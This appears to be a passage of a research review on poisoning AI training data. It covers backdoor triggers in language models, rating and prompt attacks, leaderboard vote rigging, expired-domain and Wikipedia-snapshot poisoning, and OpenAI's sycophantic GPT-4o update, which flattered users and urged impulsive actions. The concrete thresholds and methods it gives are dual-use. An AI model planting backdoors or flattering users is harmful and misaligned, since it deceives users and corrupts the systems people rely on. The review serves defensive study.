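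Wei and colleagues also tested whether a developer could need less real data by choosing it more carefully. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output. They assigned each real image of these classes a cost of 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 for a plane or a car, and used a method based on linear programming to search for the lowest-cost mix that would meet the target. With only 33% real data, all four classes met it, at a total cost of about 44,000 units per round. Ordinary samples of real data met the target when they made up 80% of the mix, at a cost of 65,600 units, but not when they made up 50%, at a cost of 41,000.

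This saving meant that the developer no longer added a representative sample of the real distribution. The target shares and the reported cost per image imply that about 97% of the added real images belonged to the four protected classes. Unprotected classes that users did not favour received almost no support. This design suits a developer who knows which kinds of output need protection. It offers little against attackers whose target is unknown, because the developer would not know which real examples to add.

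Honest curation can also do harm when two services train on each other's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, one for users who preferred warm colours and the other for users who preferred cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 4,000 real images and 4,000 selected ones, some of which could come from the other model. In the run whose convergence they plot, both models had almost stopped changing by round 54.

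Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 selected images per round to the training set of the warm-colour model. The extra images raised the model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in one setting with a higher percentage. There, the added images reflected more of the opposite preference, so more curation moved the model further from what its own users wanted. The larger training set also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may account for part of the change in reward.

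Zhang and colleagues explain this reversal with a flawed theoretical example. It couples a text model with an image model, and more curation lowers the text model's reward at their joint resting point. But with the published numbers, repeated retraining moves the pair away from that point, because each pass through both models multiplies one type of error by about −1.64. The conclusion holds if the coupling is weakened by averaging the matrix that describes the image model's response with the identity matrix. Errors then shrink by at least 10% per pass, and more curation still lowers the reward.

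The other service's honest users have much the same effect on the warm-colour model as hostile choosers, and a constant supply of real images did not prevent the loss. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that when the share of real data is above a certain level, each model's reward differs from its reward under training on real data alone by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share. Real data thus limits how far the reward can move, but whether it rises or falls depends on which images are selected.

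## Language-model experiments on diluting poison with clean data

In the image experiments, real pictures counteracted the attack because they contained every class in its proper proportion. But an attacker who targets a language model can choose something that real text hardly ever contains, such as an invented trigger phrase. If clean data, meaning data the attacker has not influenced, weakens such an attack in proportion to its amount, then doubling the clean data halves the effect, and very large training sets are safe from small attackers. Several groups have tested this with language models, but almost all trained on the poisoned data only once, without a retraining loop.

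### The number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the largest test, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The poison was meant to make the model output gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

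Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of the model's text rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed a constant share of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

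In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how many clean ones came in between. However, the attack required more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in a single update.

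Fine-tuning gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that a training set 100 times as large requires only about three to five more poisoned examples for the same success rate, though they caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

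The number of poisoned examples required depends on the training settings and on the behaviour the attacker wants. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned ones at the lowest learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and only 20 at a rate 16 times as high. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for a backdoor that controls how an AI agent calls software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Even at 49% of the data, 750 poisoned examples were not enough. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, so they are weaker evidence about dilution than the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

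### Why ordinary text leaves a rare trigger alone

A simple counting model explains most of this. Suppose a phrase occurs in b poisoned documents and h honest ones. A language model that fits its training data exactly will continue the phrase in the attacker's way with probability

b/(b + h).

The formula does not count documents without the phrase. If b is 250 and h is zero, the probability is 100%, whether the training set contains a million other documents or a billion. Adding 750 honest documents that use the phrase normally would lower it to 25%. Real models do not fit rare patterns as quickly as the formula implies, which is presumably why 100 poisoned documents failed.

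Real data therefore corrects a model where it contains contrary examples, and ordinary text has none for an invented phrase. In theory, an output keeps at least 1/(1+λ) of its real frequency, but the phrase's unpoisoned continuations have a real frequency of zero, so their minimum is also zero.

For a common phrase, h grows with the training set, so doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's effect when that effect is small. The effect depends on the poison's share of the examples that bear on the same behaviour, which can be close to 100% even when its share of the whole training set is tiny.

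### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up another model's habits from text that does not visibly show them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Every request for one of these lists included the name Michael.

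After training on 5,000 such lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The retrained model answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

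Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training attributes the German habit mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the regression, the fraction of the habit that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

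L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. With 100,000 unrelated examples it stays at 3%.

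The experiments show the same pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. They found a smaller effect in a safety setting, using examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, it did so 15.7% of the time.

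The effect has limits. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The clean lists were also model outputs, so the experiment did not test the effect of human-written data. The results still show that a developer cannot judge a batch of synthetic data by training on that batch alone.

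### Clean training after the poison

A backdoor can fade if the model stops seeing poisoned data, which doesn't happen when clean and poisoned data are mixed throughout training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text, the attack slowly became less reliable. In the Llama experiments, they also tried putting all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning. About 100,000 clean examples then reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero, although these were ordinary instructions that did not contradict the backdoor. Further training presumably overwrites some of what the model has learned, even if the new data is unrelated.

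Training on examples that contradict the poisoned behaviour can weaken it with far less data. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%, and the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. A developer using this method has to know which behaviour to counter, but not necessarily the trigger.

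Other backdoors are more persistent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that in models trained to operate a computer through typed commands, backdoors from poisoned pretraining text survived three later stages of clean training. These stages used example answers, preferences between answers, and tasks with automatically checked results. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors decayed at different rates depending on how the poison was mixed in, but they had too few cases to explain why.

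The outcome of a retraining loop therefore depends on whether poison enters the training data again in later rounds. Hostile users can supply more of it every round. Real data can also reintroduce it, because text from the open web is not necessarily clean. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attempt to place a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting that comment into a language model's training set. If a developer reuses a fixed real dataset that contains poisoned documents, the model trains on them again every round.

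### Shifts in overall quality and in brand preferences

General damage does depend on the poison's share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the tokens in pretraining and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. If a is 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter.

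Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum. The parameters then move a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near an optimum rises with the square of that distance. To explain other exponents, they propose a model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples during training reduces exposure to poison but loses some of that information. Adding clean data still reduces the damage for any positive exponent, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

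Brand preferences are a less clear case. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the smallest model, the rate was 55% without poison, and 58%, 65% and 74% when poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens, respectively.

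The apparent effect of the poisoned share may be partly or wholly due to the number of poisoned tokens, which rose at the same time. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more poisoned tokens at the same share. Comparing models of different sizes therefore helps to separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
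|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models trained on similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts, even when the poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. The comparison is rough, since larger models may also learn more from each example. But it suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, even for opinions about well-known companies, perhaps because ordinary text rarely compares the two companies directly.

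Later instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the effect, reducing the shift in the largest model from between 11 and 19 points to about 3.

### Users who can only prompt and rate

In these experiments the attacker wrote or altered training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers with much less access. They could write prompts and rate the model's answers, as any chatbot user can, but they could not write the answers. The attackers aimed to change the answers other people got when they asked about the same subject in the normal way.

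Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main training method was KTO, which makes positively rated answers more likely and negatively rated ones less likely. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were malicious and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences.

One attack promoted the claim that an invented animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that other users would ask. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In a third attack, the model came to prefer an insecure way of connecting to a financial service and wrote code with this flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

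Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. The malicious examples made up 1% of the total, but probably almost all of the feedback on the targeted claim.

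Because these attackers can write prompts, they also have an advantage over the choosers in the rare-type calculation, where a type of output the model never produces stays at zero. A suitable prompt can make the model produce a claim it would not otherwise make, and a positive rating can then reinforce that claim.

The poisoning had much less effect on open-ended answers. For the invented animal and the financial news, these did not change even with 2,000 malicious examples in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing a common but insecure line of code, than to make it assert something that contradicts what it has learned.

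The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. They describe the effect as comparable to that of KTO, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. All these results come from a single round of training on small open models, without the safeguards a commercial service might have.

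### Poison that passes through synthetic text

In a retraining loop, poison has to reappear in the model's output to reach the next version. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data that was 2% poisoned, had it answer ordinary queries, and counted the answers that contained the attacker's content. With existing attacks, at most about 1% of answers did, and usually far fewer, even when the attack almost always worked on the targeted prompts. The main reason is that ordinary queries rarely activate the poison. In the query collections they examined, no more than 0.24% of queries concerned the poisoned subjects.

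They then tested attacks designed to spread, which hide the attacker's message inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects. The poisoned model learns to insert the message when answering unrelated queries too. In the most effective versions, up to 88% of the synthetic answers contained the message, and models trained on those answers learned to insert it as well. But a message that appears in most answers is easy to notice, and many versions also worked less reliably on the prompts they targeted.

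Liang and colleagues also ran a loop of five generations, in which each model was trained on the previous one's synthetic data. The success of ordinary poisoning dropped sharply after the first generation, while the spreading attack stayed effective throughout and sometimes became stronger. They report no real data in these rounds, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would still work with the standard remedy of mixing in real data.

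Whether real data dilutes the poison depends on how strongly later models amplify it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers contain the message. If later models only reproduce the message at the rate found in their training data, making each training set half real halves that rate every round, and after five rounds it falls below 2%. But the first model in these experiments inserted the message far more often than it appeared in the training data, which was only 2% poisoned. If later models amplify it in the same way, even 90% real data would not remove it, because the message would still appear in 6% of the next training set, three times the share in the first model's data. Liang and colleagues did not measure how strongly later generations amplify diluted poison.

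Poison can also pass from a teacher model to a student model trained to imitate it. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines a method in which the student writes answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. When a small share of the prompts contained the trigger, the student reliably acquired the teacher's backdoor. Attacks that forced a particular label succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the backdoor generally activated on fewer than 5% of clean prompts.

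A backdoor that responds to something common can pass to a new model even when its trigger is absent from the training data. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), student image classifiers learned from a poisoned teacher's outputs on clean images. Backdoors with artificial triggers almost disappeared in the students, but one that depended on features of ordinary images kept a success rate above 96%.

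Mixing in clean model output can stop some habits from passing from a teacher model to a student. According to Clarke and colleagues, an earlier study of subliminal learning found that a habit barely passed to the student when 25% of the training data came from a teacher without it. That habit had no trigger, so the clean examples directly contradicted it. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, where a name triggered the habit, clean output from the same model strengthened the transfer.

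Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions.

### Single rounds and full loops

Only one of these studies repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier versions, and its loop did not include real data.

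| Study | Attacker's access | Training | Clean data mixed with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Supplies training examples | Single round, sometimes followed by clean training | Yes |
| *SilentCall* | Supplies fine-tuning examples | Single round | Yes |
| Clarke and colleagues | Supplies fine-tuning examples | Single round | Yes |
| Graf and colleagues | Posts text on web pages | Single pretraining run, then clean tuning | Yes |
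| Hillel and colleagues | Writes prompts and rates answers | Single round | Yes |
| *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* | Controls the teacher model | One step from teacher to student | Yes, as clean prompts |
| Liang and colleagues | Supplies fine-tuning examples | Five generations | Only in the first generation |

Repeated retraining could weaken or strengthen a small attack. Suppose an attacker places 20 poisoned examples in each round's new data, and the model needs 250 to learn the behaviour. If the developer discards old data, much of the poison's effect might fade between rounds, and the attack might never succeed. If the developer keeps everything, the pool contains 260 poisoned examples after 13 rounds, which is enough to teach the behaviour even though their share of the pool has not risen. Accumulating data limits the random errors that cause model collapse,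 but it also preserves every poisoned example.

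## Evidence from deployed systems

Adversarial curation can work against a commercial model only if the developer trains on users' choices and hostile users can make enough of those choices. Real data can counteract the attack only to the extent that it is free of model output and planted material. There is evidence on each of these points, but it comes from different systems.

### User choices in training data

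The JourneyDB pictures come from a public Discord channel where Midjourney users request pictures and choose which to enlarge. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in *JourneyDB* that they downloaded the channel's history and kept about 4.7 million pictures with their prompts. Ferbach and colleagues describe the dataset as containing only pictures that users enlarged, though *JourneyDB* does not state this outright.

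The pictures come from about 1.7 million distinct prompts, or an average of 2.7 pictures per prompt. Users must often have run the same prompt again or enlarged several pictures from one set, whereas the standard choice rule allows exactly one pick per set. A hostile user could do the same to add more pictures than an honest user who enlarges a single favourite. Sun and colleagues report human checks only for the 5,402 pictures in their test set, about 0.1% of the total. Attackers would have had to enlarge about 47,000 pictures to supply 1% of the dataset.

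Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well models understand generated images. It is not Midjourney's own training set, so it does not show that a commercial retraining loop uses such data.

Midjourney collects users' choices for its own models. In *V8 Rating Party!*, the company asks users to pick the more beautiful of two pictures or skip the pair. *High-res rating* similarly asks for rankings to "improve the model". According to *Rank images from all time!*, the company also had users rank pictures from all its earlier versions before making version 7 the default, hoping to bring some of their qualities into new models.

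Midjourney describes the version 8 pictures as deliberately plain and sometimes bad, so it presumably uses the rankings to learn what people like and does not train on the winning pictures. If so, the danger is a poisoned scoring model, as in Wei and Zhang's experiments. The pictures come from random community prompts, so an attacker cannot choose the topic but can use the skip button to vote only on pairs that matter to the attack. Midjourney evidently expects some insincere votes, since it asks users in *Video rating party! Round 1* not to pick extremely broken videos even if they find them funny.

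Chatbot developers also train on user data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. OpenAI adds that people who have opted out can still rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for the chatbot Claude. Anthropic trains on chats if the user allows it. When a user rates an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, so a hostile conversation could stay available for several rounds of training. Anthropic also removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before using the rating. This protects privacy, but could make a coordinated group of raters harder to find unless the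 company checks for one before removing the link.

These policies show that the companies can use conversations and ratings for training. They do not specify how much weight ratings receive, how the companies filter them, or how much other data the companies mix in.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User ratings have already helped push a widely used model in a direction its developer did not want, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began a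 rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such updates in two steps. The model first learns from example answers written by people or by existing models. It then writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, where a weighted set of reward signals determines which kinds of answer become more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

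Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect when combined. Suppose flattering answers score 1 point lower than plain ones on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w, flattering answers gain 2w − 1 points overall, so training discourages flattery when w is below 0.5 and encourages it when w is above 0.5. Two changes that each raise w from 0.4 to 0.49 would pass separate tests, but together they would raise it to 0.58, and training would encourage flattery.

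OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Users may like flattery, so a test of their approval was unlikely to reveal it as a fault. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because people do not understand all the ways it can go wrong.

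The episode does not test mixing in real data, because the ratings acted through a reward signal and OpenAI's account does not describe repeated retraining on selected outputs. It does show that example answers from the first step of training did not prevent the shift. According to OpenAI, another reward signal was the counterweight that mattered. The shift was also broad enough for OpenAI to notice within days of release, whereas a false claim about one obscure subject would have affected far fewer conversations.

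### Noise in ordinary feedback

Feedback from ordinary users is hard to interpret, which makes a hostile minority harder to recognise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied reactions that users wrote in their chats, rather than clicks on rating buttons. It used real conversations from two datasets, LMSYS, which came from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, which came from a service that offered free access in exchange for the logs.

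Researchers first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of these later messages contained feedback. Most of it was rephrased requests, corrections and the like, and praise was rare. Two trained annotators did not always agree on whether a message contained feedback at all, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

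GPT-4o-mini did worse, finding only 36% of the messages that contained feedback even with the researchers' best instructions, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Liu and colleagues used this method to compare 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection. Random labelling errors would make real differences between the groups look smaller.

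Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. A developer who rewards praised answers would therefore train partly on successful attempts to misuse the model, even without an organised attack on the training process.

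Liu and colleagues found that training a model to give praised answers and avoid criticised ones can make it worse. Using the content of complaints to write better answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Random choices would only weaken the signal from other users, but coordinated choices add up. This happened in experiments by Hillel and colleagues, where hostile ratings on one subject made up just 1% of the training examples.

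### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide the best evidence on how many hostile votes it takes to change a result. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model by fitting the choice rule that Ferbach and colleagues use, with K = 2, and ranks the models by score.

An attacker who wants to promote one model on Chatbot Arena must first recognise its answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to identify 25 models by their style. It was correct for about 79% of answers to unfamiliar prompts. The attacker can then vote for the target whenever it appears, but Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models, so a given model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons.

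Min and colleagues found a more efficient method that uses every comparison. The site fits all scores together, so even a vote between two other models can change the target's rank, for instance by lowering the score of a rival just above it. The attacker calculates which vote helps the target most and casts it.

Researchers tested two ways of rigging a model leaderboard on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site. In an idealised test where the attacker always knew which models were answering, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model by about ten places when they included comparisons between other models. Voting only on the target's own comparisons raised it by four. Under some conditions, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Filtering out votes that contradicted the models' past results still left the broader method with a gain of six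 or seven places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller public dataset from the same site, now called LMArena, with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, and some gained as many as 20 places with up to 10,000 votes.

| Study | Votes in the dataset | Rigged votes | Gain in rank |
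|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, voting only on the target's comparisons | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 4 places on average |
| Min and colleagues, using every comparison | 1.7 million | 20,000 | About 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | 2 to 3 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places |

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no dishonest votes. The attacker writes prompts in a language that the target model handles unusually well and votes for whichever answer is better. Adding comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Each vote is correct, so a check for dishonest voting would not detect the attack. A chatbot that learns from ratings could have the same weakness if attackers can decide which subjects receive the most feedback.

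The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Rankings differ in this respect from the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, because rigged votes are counted together with all the honest ones.

Changing a ranking is also easier than changing a trained model. Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and attackers control 2% of the votes and always choose B. A's win rate falls to 58.8%, and its lead shrinks by about 9 points on the site's scale. This can reorder models with nearly equal scores, and Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of such scores were among the easiest to move. If a developer trained on the same votes, the preferred kind of answer would win 58.8% of pairs instead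 of 60%, and users probably wouldn't notice a difference after one round of training. Neither study trained a model on the rigged votes, so the effect over many rounds or on a narrow subject wasn't measured.

### Planted material in web datasets

Real data can also contain an attacker's material. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets that consist of captions and links to pictures, which users have to download from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can replace its pictures.

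An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day of its release, when domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests they received over six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

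To test targeted poisoning, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither experiment involved a generative model, but both show that a targeted attack can succeed with a tiny share of the data.

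Many developers train on regular snapshots of Wikipedia, and a harmful edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, based on how long editors take to undo bad edits. The real figure would be lower because of limits on rapid editing.

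Maintainers can fix some of these weaknesses by publishing a hash of each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But checking them also rules out pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original files exactly.

A dataset made of links can yield different images each time it is downloaded, so a developer has to keep the original files to be sure the real data stays fixed.

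### AI-written text on the web

Even without an attacker, newly collected web text is partly synthetic. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many language-model developers use. They corrected for errors in their detection tools, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI-written text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

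The share varies widely between sources. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. On .com sites it was almost 30%, compared with about 6% on American government and university sites. Earlier estimates for single platforms, collected in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), range from about 2.5% of Reddit posts to roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora.

A developer who treats such a crawl as real data adds less human writing than intended. Suppose half of a training set comes from the crawl and half from the developer's own model. If 24% of the crawl is synthetic, human writing makes up only 38% of the training set, or about 34% for English pages. With the 38% share, the guaranteed minimum for each type of output, which holds even if models never produce it, is 38% of its natural frequency instead of 50%. As with any biased source, adding more of the same data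 would not correct this.

This calculation is rough. Visokay and colleagues counted pages, not words, and a page that AI has only edited still contains human writing. Developers also filter web text and give some sources more weight. They could rely more on university and government sites, but the subjects and style of those sites are not typical of the web. Older crawls contain far less AI-written text, but they lack recent information. So the fresh data that in theory lets a model keep improving is also the most likely to contain other models' output.

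### What outsiders can observe

Neither OpenAI's account nor the leaderboard studies document a case in which hostile users changed a commercial model by choosing among its outputs. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks of the kind they had described by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now supplied different pictures. In one dataset they found a single such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. But they searched data from 2021 and 2022 for only one method of attack, and their search could not have detected people misusing ratings.

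A successful attack on a narrow subject would be hard to recognise from outside. If half the retraining data is real and a fifth of choices are hostile, the targeted claim would rise from 0.1% to about 0.25% of answers by the rare-type calculation. Someone who collected 1,000 answers on the subject would expect to see the claim two or three times instead of once, which could easily be chance.

Even a clear change would have several possible explanations. Honest users might like the claim, the developer might have changed its training method, or the model might have picked up the claim from web pages that other models wrote. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know which conversations and ratings entered training, how the developer filtered them, and how much other data it added. Developers keep most of this secret. A developer could also test the effect of the suspect ratings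 by training one version of a model with them and one without, but outsiders cannot run that test on a commercial model.

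## Tests of protections for the synthetic data itself

Adding real data does not change the synthetic items that hostile users have picked, but a developer can also screen those items, or the choices that selected them, before training. In the rare-type calculation, an attack grows rapidly once λφ(K−1) reaches about 1, so a protection can work by lowering the synthetic-to-real ratio λ, the malicious share φ or the choice size K. Researchers have tested several protections, mostly against honest errors and rarely against an attacker who adapts to them.

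### How an outside verifier adds information

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a loop that uses real data only to train the first model. Their theory covers linear regression, where a true rule θ* links the inputs x to a number y. A verifier has a rough idea of this rule, namely that it lies within a distance r of some centre θ_c. It accepts a synthetic example if

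|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r·|x| + σ_c,

where σ_c allows for noise. The developer learns only whether the verifier accepts or rejects each example, and trains the next model on the accepted ones.

Suppose sampling error has made the model's predictions too high. Its synthetic labels are then too high as well, and a good verifier rejects more of the high labels than the low ones. The remaining labels are lower on average, which moves the next model back towards the truth. Without a verifier, the new labels repeat the existing error on average.

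After one round, the expected squared error has three parts. The first is new sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows. The second is what remains of the first model's error after filtering, which removes only some of it even with a perfect verifier and unlimited synthetic data. The third is any bias in the verifier. If that bias is small and synthetic examples are plentiful, the retrained model is more accurate than the one trained on real data alone.

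Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from θ_c after k rounds is at most

ρ^(2k) · (starting squared distance) + (accumulated sampling noise),

where ρ is below 1. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise term vanishes too and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but does not change the end point.

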